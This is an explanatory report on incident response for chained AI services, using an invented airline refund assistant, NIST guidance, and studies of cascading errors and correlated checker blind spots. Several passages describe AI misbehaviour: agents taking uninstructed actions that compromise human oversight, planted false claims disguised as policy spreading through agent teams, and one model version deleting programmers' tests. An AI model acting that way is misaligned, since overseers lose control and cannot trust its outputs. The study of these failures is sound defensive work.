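# Incidents in services built from chained AI models, and how to plan the response

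## What a chained AI service is and what classical incident management covers

A chained AI service is an online service that passes each request through several components, which may be AI models, search indexes or software tools, and uses the output of each as the input to the next. Examples include a chatbot that looks up company documents before it answers and an assistant that can book, cancel or pay on a customer's behalf. The components often belong to different companies. A model provider runs a model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. The deployer builds the model into a service and is responsible to its users.

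Incident management is how an organisation prepares for, responds to and learns from problems in its computer systems. The standard US guidance comes from computer security, where problems usually start with an attacker. A chained AI service can do real damage without an attacker, and even while every server is running and the logs show no errors. Such damage is hard to notice, and an organisation can't respond until it notices.

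### An invented refund assistant

Suppose an airline runs a refund assistant that handles 20,000 requests a day, about 14 a minute. A passenger writes that she cancelled her flight and wants her money back. A router classifies the message and sends it down the refund path. A document index then fetches the passages of the fare rules that best match her ticket. A drafting model, which the airline buys through a provider's API, uses those passages to write a reply and propose an amount. Engineers call this use of fetched passages retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A second model checks the proposal and approves or refuses it. If it approves, a payment tool sends the money to her card.

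The control plane manages these five components. It consists of the systems that determine which model runs, with which settings and permissions, and how much traffic it gets. The airline's engineers use it to change the router's rules, edit the standing instructions sent to the drafting model with every request, or raise the amount the payment tool may send without human approval.

Suppose that one night the airline's weekly rebuild of its document index brings back last year's fare rules. The next morning, the drafting model receives an old rule from the index and writes a courteous, well-organised reply based on it. The second model checks the reply against the same old rule and approves it. The airline pays some passengers money it does not owe and refuses others money it does owe. Response times are normal and no component reports an error. This is called silent degradation, meaning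 that output is wrong or worse but passes every technical health check.

### Four kinds of failure

The four names that follow are working labels and come from no standard.

An update regression is a change to a model, prompt or index that makes results worse while the service keeps running. The index rebuild is one example. Another would be a new version of the drafting model that raises the share of wrong refund decisions from 1% to 3%, which at 20,000 requests a day means the airline makes 600 wrong decisions a day instead of 200.

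Service-chain breakage starts when an outside component stops working, changes its behaviour or disappears from the market. The provider's API may go down for an afternoon, or the payment company may rename a data field so that the payment tool reads every amount as zero. If a provider puts a worse model behind an unchanged API, the incident could count as either service-chain breakage or update regression. It is simpler to call it an update regression, since the service keeps running and only the answers get worse.

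A control-plane misconfiguration is a wrong routing rule, setting, system prompt (the model's standing instructions) or permission. For example, an engineer who means to send 1% of refund requests to a cheaper model might mistype the fraction and send all of them.

These three names describe where a fault enters, while cascading model failure describes how an error or overload in one component spreads to others, often growing as it does. One incident can have both kinds of label. The index rebuild was an update regression, and it became a cascading failure once the drafting model, the approving model and the payment tool had all acted on the old rule. Responders need both labels because undoing the rebuild doesn't correct the outcomes for passengers whom the assistant has already paid or refused.

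### The classical cycle and its 2025 revision

Most discussions of incident response start from Special Publication 800-61, a guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, from 2012, describes incident response as a cycle of four phases, which a malware case can illustrate. In preparation, the organisation assembles a team, tools and logs before any incident. In detection and analysis, the team confirms that odd traffic from a server is malware and finds out which other machines have it. In containment, eradication and recovery, which form one phase, the team disconnects the infected machines, removes the malware and restores clean copies. In post-incident activity, usually known as lessons learned, the team works out how the malware got in and uses the answer to improve preparation.

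That outline applies even when there is no attacker. The airline could contain its bad rebuild by switching off the payment tool, eradicate the old rules from the index, and recover by restoring the correct version and reopening the wrongly decided claims. But the process stalls before those steps, at detection, because no signal alerts the airline to the problem.

NIST replaced the 2012 text with a third revision in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the circle suited a time when incidents were fairly rare, narrow in scope and over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the revision makes incident response part of everyday risk management and arranges it under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. Govern, Identify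 and Protect replace preparation. Detect covers detection and analysis, and Respond and Recover cover containment, eradication and recovery. Lessons learned moves into Identify as a category called Improvement, which collects lessons from all six functions at any time, without waiting for the incident to end.

SP 800-61 Revision 3 contains the four-phase diagram, but the caption identifies it as the previous model, so writers who still attribute the four phases to Revision 3 have the wrong edition. This error matters little in practice, because Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best. A larger change is that Revision 3 no longer includes detailed procedures. Nelson and colleagues judged that these vary too much between technologies and go out of date too quickly for a single fixed document. An airline will therefore find no steps there for rolling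 back a model, and few for older technologies either.

### What "without lawful authority" leaves out

Revision 3 uses the definition of an incident in a US statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. The definition covers any occurrence that actually or imminently endangers, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system. It also covers actual or imminently threatened violations of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

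Under the first limb, whether the index rebuild counts as an incident depends on who changed the files. The rebuild replaced this year's rules with last year's, which damaged the integrity of the airline's information in the everyday sense, but the engineer who ran it was fully authorized to do so. If an intruder had swapped the same files, the event would clearly have counted as an incident, even though the wrong replies to passengers and the resulting harm would have been the same.

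On a plain reading of the statute, the other failures fare as follows.

| Failure at the airline | First limb: danger without lawful authority | Second limb: violation of law or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Update regression: the rebuild restores old fare rules | No, since the engineer had authority | Only if someone skipped a required security procedure, or the wrong refusals break consumer law |
| Service-chain breakage: a hardware fault takes the provider's API down | Doubtful: availability suffers, but no person acted with or without authority | Usually no |
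| Service-chain breakage: the provider withdraws the model, as its contract allows | No | No |
| Control-plane misconfiguration: a permission opens other passengers' bookings to the drafting model | Arguable: the engineer could set permissions, but perhaps not open those records | Yes, if the airline's security policy restricts access to them |
| Control-plane misconfiguration: all refunds go to a cheaper, weaker model | No | Usually no |
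| Cascading model failure | Depends on the fault that started it | Depends on the fault that started it |

Only the leaked bookings fit comfortably, because they resemble an ordinary data breach. Nelson and colleagues count a power failure as an adverse event, but they limit their guide to adverse cybersecurity events before they define an incident. This narrows the second part of the definition, which looks broader than the first because it has no condition about authority and "law" is a broad word. All seven of their example incidents involve an attacker. They treat software misconfigurations as vulnerabilities to record and assess, which an attacker might exploit.

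An organisation could solve part of this problem with a written procedure. If the airline adopted a security procedure requiring every index to pass a set of test questions before going live, an engineer who skipped the test would trigger the second limb. The procedure does not help when everyone follows it but the test questions miss the rule that changed.

Whether a problem is labelled an incident can matter even if the airline's staff would fix it anyway, because response plans attach powers to the label. Nelson and colleagues list the usual contents of a response policy, including the definition of an incident and the roles that may disconnect or shut down technology. If the airline copies the statutory definition into its policy, the duty manager's power to switch off the refund assistant may depend on whether somebody broke into the system. A supplier contract with the same wording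 could leave the provider with no duty to report a bad model update.

Most events may also involve no attacker. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* reports a forecast by Craig Porter of the research firm Gartner that at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will stem from internal policy violations rather than malicious attacks. The forecast combines staff who share too much data with AI systems that misbehave, so the airline cannot use it to estimate how often an authorised change will go wrong.

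### NIST's proposed split

NIST held a workshop on the problem on 14 May 2026, after the federal AI Action Plan had directed it to include AI in the standards for incident response. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident. The first, "AI under attack", covers adversarial compromise of an AI system's security, including prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text that a model processes), data poisoning and model theft. Its working definition keeps the phrase about lawful authority and adds the AI system and whatever it enables or creates to the things protected. The second, "misuse or malfunction", covers any incident in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, and its definition omits the phrase about lawful authority.

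In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, had already drawn this line in a 2021 white paper, which separated intentional failures such as backdoors from unintentional ones such as data drift and user error. It brought that division to the workshop. NIST added a plan for two workstreams. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction.

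Most of the airline's failures belong in the second category, and Raunak and Cihon give hallucinations and operational failures in high-stakes settings among their examples of malfunction. But the category leaves out harm that passes through the chain without any AI system malfunctioning, as when a payment company renames a data field. The second workstream would also concentrate on harm to national security and public safety. A few thousand wrong refunds threaten neither, so the airline's failures could count as an AI-induced incident and still fall outside the guidance for such incidents.

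Nelson (2026), who co-wrote Revision 3, was more cautious about extending it. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, he reminded the same audience that the guidance is for cybersecurity incidents, and asked which actual incidents would justify new text. He listed three roles for AI in an incident: the target, the deceiver (a better phishing tool, or a decoy for defenders) and the force-multiplier for attack or defence. All three assume an attacker and a defender, so they don't cover a model that is simply wrong.

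In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which are AI systems that carry out actions on their own. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or the human oversight its operator has imposed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* contrasts this with the statutory definition, in which a system or its information is the target of the incident, whereas in a control incident the AI is the source. The new definition does not assume an attacker, but it covers uninstructed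 actions rather than errors an AI makes while following instructions. It might cover an approving model that paid out above its limit, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, but it would not cover one that applied last year's rule, within its limit and as instructed.

On 2 November 2026, NIST released its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a "possible" Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, with no deadline for either. A bad index rebuild would fall under Part B, which had not been drafted as of early November.

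### The objection from reliability engineering

Engineers who run large online services may find much of this puzzling, because they already declare incidents when there is no attacker. Site reliability engineering, the practice of running software services to measured targets for speed and availability, treats a bad release as an ordinary event. Its practitioners usually release a change to a few users first, watch the measurements and return to the previous version if they worsen. IT service management, an older discipline that organises a company's computing as a set of services, has procedures for approving changes, recording configurations and holding suppliers to their contracts. Together, the two disciplines already cover bad changes, failed suppliers and wrong settings. On this view, the airline needed no new theory, only to put its document index under the same change control as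 its booking system, and it should have called the operations team instead of the security team.

Revision 3 gives the objection some support. It has entries for tracking changes, managing configurations, keeping an inventory of suppliers' services and including suppliers in incident planning. Nelson and colleagues rate all of these as medium priority, though they add no recommendation of their own for change tracking or configuration management. Robert Saul, who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, raises a milder version of the objection in his abstract for the May workshop. He writes that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline" (NIST, *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026). He sees the same planning cycle, applied to new assets, stakeholders and failure modes.

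Most of this is right. An airline with good change control would be more likely to catch the bad rebuild than one with a long manual on AI attacks. But the standard remedies assume things that a chained AI service does not reliably provide.

They assume, first, that failure shows up in the measurements. Reliability teams watch error counts, response times and load, and a wrong refund letter changes none of these. Ordinary software can also return a wrong sum without crashing, so the difference is one of degree. But when a program calculates refunds from a fare table, an automatic test can compare its output with the right answer. The drafting model produces free text, so the airline needs either a person who knows the fare rules or another model to judge it, and the second model in the chain failed for the same reason as the first. Saul acknowledges the problem in his abstract, where he lists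 silent drift in model behaviour that may not set off conventional alarms among the failure modes with no equivalent in traditional IT.

Diagnosis also depends on reproducing the fault. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Suppose the drafting model misapplies a rule in 3% of runs, independently each time. An engineer who replays a passenger's complaint ten times will get ten correct answers with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, and may well close the ticket. She would need 99 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Over the same day, the assistant makes 600 wrong decisions. Conventional software has intermittent bugs too, but they are the exception, and engineers can often remove the randomness once they suspect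 it. They may not have the controls to do so when the model is behind someone else's API.

The third point is ownership. The participants ExecutiveGov cites pointed out that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may hold the technical records and the means of repair. The airline can restore its own index from a backup, but it cannot restore last month's version of the drafting model if the provider has retired it, and it may not be able to find out what changed. The objection is stronger here than on the other two points, because supplier management has for years used the remedies that participants asked for (audit rights, notification clauses, commitments to preserve evidence). The remaining work is to decide what a model provider should promise.

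Others at the workshop and elsewhere see slightly more need for change than Saul does. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, rejects both the claim that an existing plan covers AI and the claim that AI requires starting over. His abstract in the NIST collection keeps the classical cycle but identifies one weakness in each of detection, containment, recovery and forensics. He argues that forensics fails unless the organisation recorded, before the incident, the conditions needed to reproduce the system's behaviour. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control, so it adds observability and controllability as criteria. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank possible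 work on AI security, and response playbooks suited to AI supply chains came third for cost-effectiveness.

These are judgements by practitioners, several of whom sell or build such services, and the expert ranking concerned security incidents. None of these sources measured how often a conventional plan fails on a chained AI service. But Saul and Lambros both keep the cycle and want the records in place before the incident, although they start from opposite emphases. For the airline, that would mean storing with each refund decision which versions of the index, the prompt and the two models produced it.

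## How one component's error spreads through the chain

The airline's bad index rebuild set off a content cascade, in which one component's output is wrong but well formed, and the next component treats it as trusted input. In a load cascade, one component slows down or stops, and the components that depend on it wait and retry. The waiting and repeated calls use up memory, connections or quota that other requests need, so few answers arrive, even though all of them may be correct.

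Reliability engineers use the term "cascading failure" mainly for overload. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on site reliability engineering, defines it as a failure that grows over time through positive feedback. In its example, a search service runs on several identical copies of a program. When one copy fails from overload, its traffic moves to the others, and the extra load makes each of them more likely to fail, until none is left. A content cascade in a straight chain has no such loop. The old fare rule passes through each component once but becomes harder to undo along the way, going from a wrong line of text at the index to money on somebody's card at the payment tool. Feedback occurs when components repeatedly read one another's output, as groups of AI agents do.

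The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common security weaknesses, added cascading failures to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The security company Tenable (2025) summarises the entry as a single error or false signal in one agent that spreads through linked agents and amplifies the damage. In *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent System Needs Cascade Detection*, the developer Nicolas Fainstein quotes what he says is the formal definition, which lists hallucination (a confident statement with no basis), malicious input, corrupted tools and poisoned memory as possible starting faults. OWASP therefore includes cascades that no attacker started, which the statutory definition in SP 800-61 mostly does not. But OWASP's definition is about autonomous agents, and the airline's fixed chain fits only if that term is read loosely.

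### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a service has six components and each one, tested alone on good input, gives a correct result 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any single error makes the final answer wrong, the service is correct with probability 0.98⁶, or about 89%. At 20,000 requests a day, it would give about 2,280 wrong answers daily.

The same arithmetic applies to outages. *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin et al., 2017) starts from the rule that a service is only as available as the things it depends on. Retrying is a simple remedy for outages. In a worked example from IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems*, a program calls a service that is available 99% of the time and retries once after a failure. The program succeeds 99.99% of the time, because it fails only if both attempts fail. This works only if the program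 can tell that the first attempt failed. The drafting model returns a wrong refund with the same success code as a right one, so nothing triggers a retry, and the model would read the same outdated rule the second time anyway.

The formula's figure of 89% assumes that the six components err independently, and it is close to the worst case. If no two errors ever fell on the same request, the six error rates would add up to 12% and the service would be right 88% of the time. If all six components failed on exactly the same 2% of requests, perhaps tickets that combine several airlines, it would be right 98% of the time. A chain whose components share weaknesses therefore does better than the formula predicts. However, a checker is less effective when it shares weaknesses with the component it checks, because it misses more of that component's errors.

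The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that components pass bad input along without making it worse. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a study of 150 incidents, reports that retrieval failures multiplied downstream generation errors by 2.3. A model that has to write a coherent answer from irrelevant passages invents more. The paper does not explain how the multiplier was calculated, so the finding that errors increased is more reliable than the size of the increase. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which the later stages of a pipeline for estimating a probability committed to a confident number without checking that the earlier stages had found any real evidence. Faulty runs also often finish without any hard error signal, according to *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent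 systems.

### What gets past a checker

The natural remedy is to put a checker at the end of the chain. If the earlier components are wrong on a share *e* of requests and the checker catches a share *c* of those errors, users still receive wrong answers to a share *e*(1 − *c*) of requests. With *e* at 11.4% and *c* at 80%, 2.3% of answers are wrong, or about 460 a day.

People can easily overestimate *c*, because it depends on which errors they use to test the checker. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that the test has to use the drafting model's own errors rather than invented ones or another model's. A checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still accept the ones its upstream model tends to make.

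The same paper explains why adding checks may achieve little. Suppose a checker passes 200 of 1,000 wrong refund drafts. If every draft had the same 20% chance of passing each check, three checks in a row would let through 1,000 × 0.2³, or 8. But if 150 of the drafts contain an error the checker can never detect, and it misses 50 of the other 850 by chance, three checks would let through those 150 and almost none of the others. More runs of the same checker, or more checkers that miss the same errors, would not catch the 150.

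An airline that estimated its error rate from the checker's verdicts would miss all of those 150. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) analyses services in which a cheap model answers and a verifier accepts or rejects the answer. It conjectures that the errors in the verifier's blind spot set a minimum for the error rate that users experience. A company that trains the cheap model on accepted answers makes matters worse, because it teaches the model precisely the errors that the verifier misses.

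### Why different models make the same mistakes

Many models on the market are adaptations of a smaller number of base models, which companies train on large, overlapping collections of text. A mistake in a base model can survive in every adaptation. If the airline's drafting model and checker share a base model, the checker is less likely to catch the mistakes that the drafting model inherited from it.

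*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this excess over chance may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. But that alone would not explain why models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size, agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although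 Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A deployer that bought one for drafting and the other for checking would, in effect, have used the same model for both.

Newer models still tend to be wrong on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of cases and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08², or 0.64%, of cases. With error rate *p* and correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of cases, which is 4.8% for *p* = 0.08 and *ρ* = 0.56. The second judge would then be wrong on about 60% of the cases the first gets wrong. If a drafting model and its checker erred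 in this pattern, a checker with 92% accuracy would catch only about 40% of the drafting errors. The 40% is an illustration, because refund letters are a different task from choosing between two responses, but it shows how far *c* can fall below a checker's headline accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues express the information lost to correlation as an equivalent number of independent judges. A panel of *n* judges carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their judgements. Ten judgements from small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with an average correlation of 0.21, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4. The measure describes information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

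Choosing judges from different companies made almost no difference to how often they shared errors on the same benchmark. Frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. Using a different model from the one being checked does seem to help. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For each model, the odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. Even a second review by the same model can add findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of paired reviews by one model overlapped by 52.2%.

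The most independent pairs Hossain and colleagues found combined a frontier model with a small open-weight one, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on that benchmark the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On a second dataset the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. A weak checker is independent partly because it makes many mistakes of its own, so the airline can't choose a checker by independence alone.

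None of this would have prevented the error caused by the airline's bad index. Even two unrelated models will produce the same wrong refund if both use the same wrong rule. To catch the error, the checker would have needed another source for the rules, such as the fare table in the booking system.

Shared models can also expose separate organisations to the same failures. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a compromised AI supply chain as a common-mode risk, one that can hit otherwise independent organisations at once. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which nothing was compromised. Twenty employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their model ranked highest for the same job. With random rankings, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interviews. When each employer picked a language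 model at random, about 20% received none.

### How waiting and retrying overload a service

A component that is merely slow can start a load cascade. Suppose the refund assistant can work on 20 requests at once and each takes six seconds. At 14 requests a minute, it has one or two in progress. If the payment company's service then begins to take two minutes to respond, the assistant can finish only 10 requests a minute. The queue grows by four a minute, and after an hour 240 passengers are waiting. If the airline's baggage chatbot shares that 20-request limit, its users wait too, although it never calls the payment company. In 8 of 10 timeout incidents, Paul and Nandy found that a single slow tool cut the throughput of the whole system by 60% to 80% within minutes.

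Retries make a failure worse because they multiply from layer to layer. Suppose the web page, the program that coordinates the chain and the payment tool each retry a failed call up to three times. The page may call the coordinator four times, each of those calls may run the tool four times, and each run may call the payment company four times. One refund can then produce up to 4³ = 64 calls to the payment company. If every attempt fails, 14 refund requests a minute become almost 900 calls a minute to a service that was already failing. In IEEE Computer Society's example, a single retry raised availability to 99.99%, but the same article warns of retry storms when calls pass through more layers.

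An AI agent can block its own work by making too many tool calls at once. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that turns one user's request into dozens of simultaneous tool calls, all of which draw on that user's allowance. The first few calls use up the allowance, and the gateway refuses the rest. The agent's retries hit the same limit, and the session ends with none of the work done. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents of roughly this kind, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries.

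One fault can set off both kinds of cascade. Paul and Nandy report a retry loop that ran up $2,400 in API calls over a weekend. It began with a content fault, a malformed response from a tool. The software had no rule for giving up on that error and did not wait longer after each failed attempt, so it kept repeating the call. The reverse is also possible. If the airline's document search times out and the coordinator sends the request on without any documents, the drafting model will answer from whatever fare rules it learned in training. The operations team would see the slow search but might never check the letters.

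### What 150 incidents looked like

Paul and Nandy collected 97 of their incidents from public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used kits for building chained services. The other 53 are anonymised reports from companies, dated January 2024 to December 2025. An incident qualified if the system had at least two interacting AI or machine-learning components, someone had documented the root cause, and either users noticed the incident or it triggered a call to the engineer on duty. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes by the component boundary where each began, then grouped the modes into five categories.

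| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share | Most common mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Index drifts or goes stale (10.7% of all incidents) |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Hallucination from irrelevant context (8.0%) |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | Cascade of API timeouts (6.7%) |
| Orchestration, the program that coordinates the steps | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or deadlock (6.0%) |
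| Integration, the data formats between components | 24 | 16.0% | Wrong conversion of data types (5.3%) |

The categories are close in size, and none accounts for much more than a tenth of the incidents. The airline's rebuild belongs to the largest category.

In 34% of incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through later components. In 51%, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. Operators took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At the refund assistant's volume, about 84,000 requests would arrive before a silent failure was detected, compared with about 170 for a crash.

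The 53 company reports come from a small number of organisations, as Paul and Nandy acknowledge, and outsiders cannot check them. The public reports come disproportionately from users of two kits. Paul and Nandy also left out external outages unless the system's own design had amplified them, which makes sense for a study of chains but raises the 34%. The figures for silent failure, 51% and 4.2 days, are probably too low, because a fault that nobody found has no documented root cause and so could not enter the collection. The 4.2 days is also a mean reported without a median, and a few long cases could account for much of it, such as the index with mismatched components that fed a model irrelevant documents for nine days.

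The labels may also be unreliable. Paul and Nandy found a third pattern, output that is valid in form but wrong in meaning, in 22% of incidents. This pattern is hard to distinguish from silent degradation, yet they report that only 11% of incidents showed two or more of the three patterns. Either the researchers tended to give each incident one label, or the patterns differ in some way that isn't clear from the definitions. If the 11% figure is accurate, at most about one incident in nine was both silent and amplified, the combination that hurt the airline.

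At least one anecdote looks wrong. A threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between two programming languages, then failed a strict equality test. Both languages use standard double-precision arithmetic, which stores those two values as the same number, so the test would succeed. The error suggests that nobody reproduced every root cause in the collection, though it doesn't affect the totals.

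Still, the data come from systems people were using, and such evidence is scarce. The broad finding that wrong answers go unnoticed far longer than crashes would hold even if the data contained large errors, because 4.2 days is about 500 times as long as 12 minutes.

### Following one error through a group of agents

Paul and Nandy built on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, or software kits for dividing a task among several agents. It identified 14 failure modes. Faults in the system's design made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and missing or weak verification of the result 23.5%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but later researchers still use the categories. A larger study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent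 LLM Systems* (2026), sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 fine-grained types under six broad ones. Fifty runs were enough to find every broad type, but finding the rarest fine-grained types, such as an agent misreading the evidence a tool returned, took far larger samples. A deployer could therefore learn the main ways its own agents fail from a modest number of transcripts, but not the unusual ways.

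In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced how a single error spreads through teams of AI agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the standing instructions of the first or central agent, then recorded which other agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent ended up adopting the error, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. Several of these teams included an agent whose job was to review the work.

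How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Errors also became harder to correct over time, because later agents built on them. In one test, a correction at step 2 had to undo one round of contaminated work, while a correction at step 6 had to undo almost four.

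Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an epidemic model. In it, *β* is the probability that one agent's message leads a reader to adopt the error in a given round, and *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it again. The matrix *A* records which agent reads which, and its spectral radius *ρ*(*A*) measures how strongly loops between agents reinforce a message. In the early stage, the error grows if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*. For five agents that all read one another, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. In a calibration test with a meaningless codeword, the best fit for such a group was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025, so *βρ*(*A*) was 1.48, far above *δ*, and the codeword spread easily.

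The condition is no reassurance for the airline, though. In a straight chain, nothing returns to an earlier component, so *ρ*(*A*) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. But in the same calibration test, the codeword reached about 92% of the agents in a chain. An error that each component passes on with high probability will reach the end even without feedback to strengthen it.

Agents are supposed to obey their standing instructions, so the experiment with the planted notice partly measured obedience. In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into an ordinary message. When the claim was stated plainly, it seldom reached the final result, except in one setting where it did so in 47% of runs. This gives some support to the idea that several agents catch more mistakes than one. But when they presented the same claim as company policy or an urgent security warning,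 it corrupted more than three quarters of runs in every setting outside one framework, and usually nearly all of them. These were simulated attacks, but an accidental error can carry the same authority. For example, an outdated fare rule from the airline's official index looks exactly like current company policy.

As a defence, Xie and colleagues put a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender for correction. Depending on how much the operator wants to spend, it either passes uncertain claims on with a warning label or sends them for a further check against outside evidence. With the cheapest setting, 89% of runs ended without the error in the final result, compared with 32% under the baseline. Paul and Nandy correctly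 cite this as a rise in defensive success from 0.32 to 0.89, but the 0.32 comes from a method in which each agent reviews its own message before sending it. With no defence at all, about 2% of runs in a separate comparison ended without the error. Self-review worked well against the undisguised claim but failed almost completely against the disguised ones, as one would expect when the checker has the same blind spots as the author.

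The filter raised the average time for a usable result from 92 to 150 seconds, and the number of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) from about 12,700 to 21,200. The strictest setting reached 94% but needed 57,600 tokens. Two rival methods avoided the error in 79% and 76% of runs, but mostly by ruining the task, and only 11% and 16% of their runs produced a usable result. When Xie and colleagues let their filter identify bad claims without blocking them, only 3% of runs avoided the error, hardly more than with no defence.

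The filter depends on its record of confirmed claims and on the separate collection of facts that the researchers built for the further check. If the airline filled either one from its rebuilt index, the filter would approve last year's fare rule and send back any claim that contradicted it, including the correct one.

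## How a model or prompt update degrades a service that keeps running

The airline's index rebuild did not change the interface, so the other components could still query the index in the same way and get back passages in the same form. It changed only the behaviour, meaning what the answers contain. Other kinds of update can also change only the behaviour.

| What changes | Who changes it | What the deployer hears | What the rest of the chain assumes |
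|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets | The provider, or the deployer when it moves to a newer model | Possibly nothing, if the provider swaps the model behind an unchanged name | Prompts written for the old model still work |
| System prompt | The deployer in its own service, the provider in a finished product | Its own staff know about their edits, but a provider may not announce its own | Answers keep their length, tone and completeness |
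| Default reasoning effort, or how long the model works before it answers | Whoever wrote the software that sends the setting | A release note or an on-screen notice, at best | The model works as hard on each request as it did in testing |
| Document index | The deployer's data team or a search supplier | Often only the team that ran the job knows | The documents are current, and the search can compare them with a question |
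| Output format | Usually nobody on purpose, since it shifts along with the weights | Nothing | The next program finds each field where it expects it |

Many of these assumptions are never written down. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3, and checked whether each still met a list of requirements. Behaviour stayed stable or improved in most cases, but got worse in 22.9% of them. Compliance was almost twice as likely to fall sharply for requirements left out of the prompt as for those stated in it. On average, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 14% less likely than the May version to mention customer support information. If the airline's old drafting model always told refused passengers how to appeal, nobody may have thought to put that in the prompt. A new version could leave it out, and a test that checks only the refund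 amount would still pass.

A new model version does not always behave like the one before it. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 kept all the small tests that programmers had written into their Python code, Haiku 3.5 deleted all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

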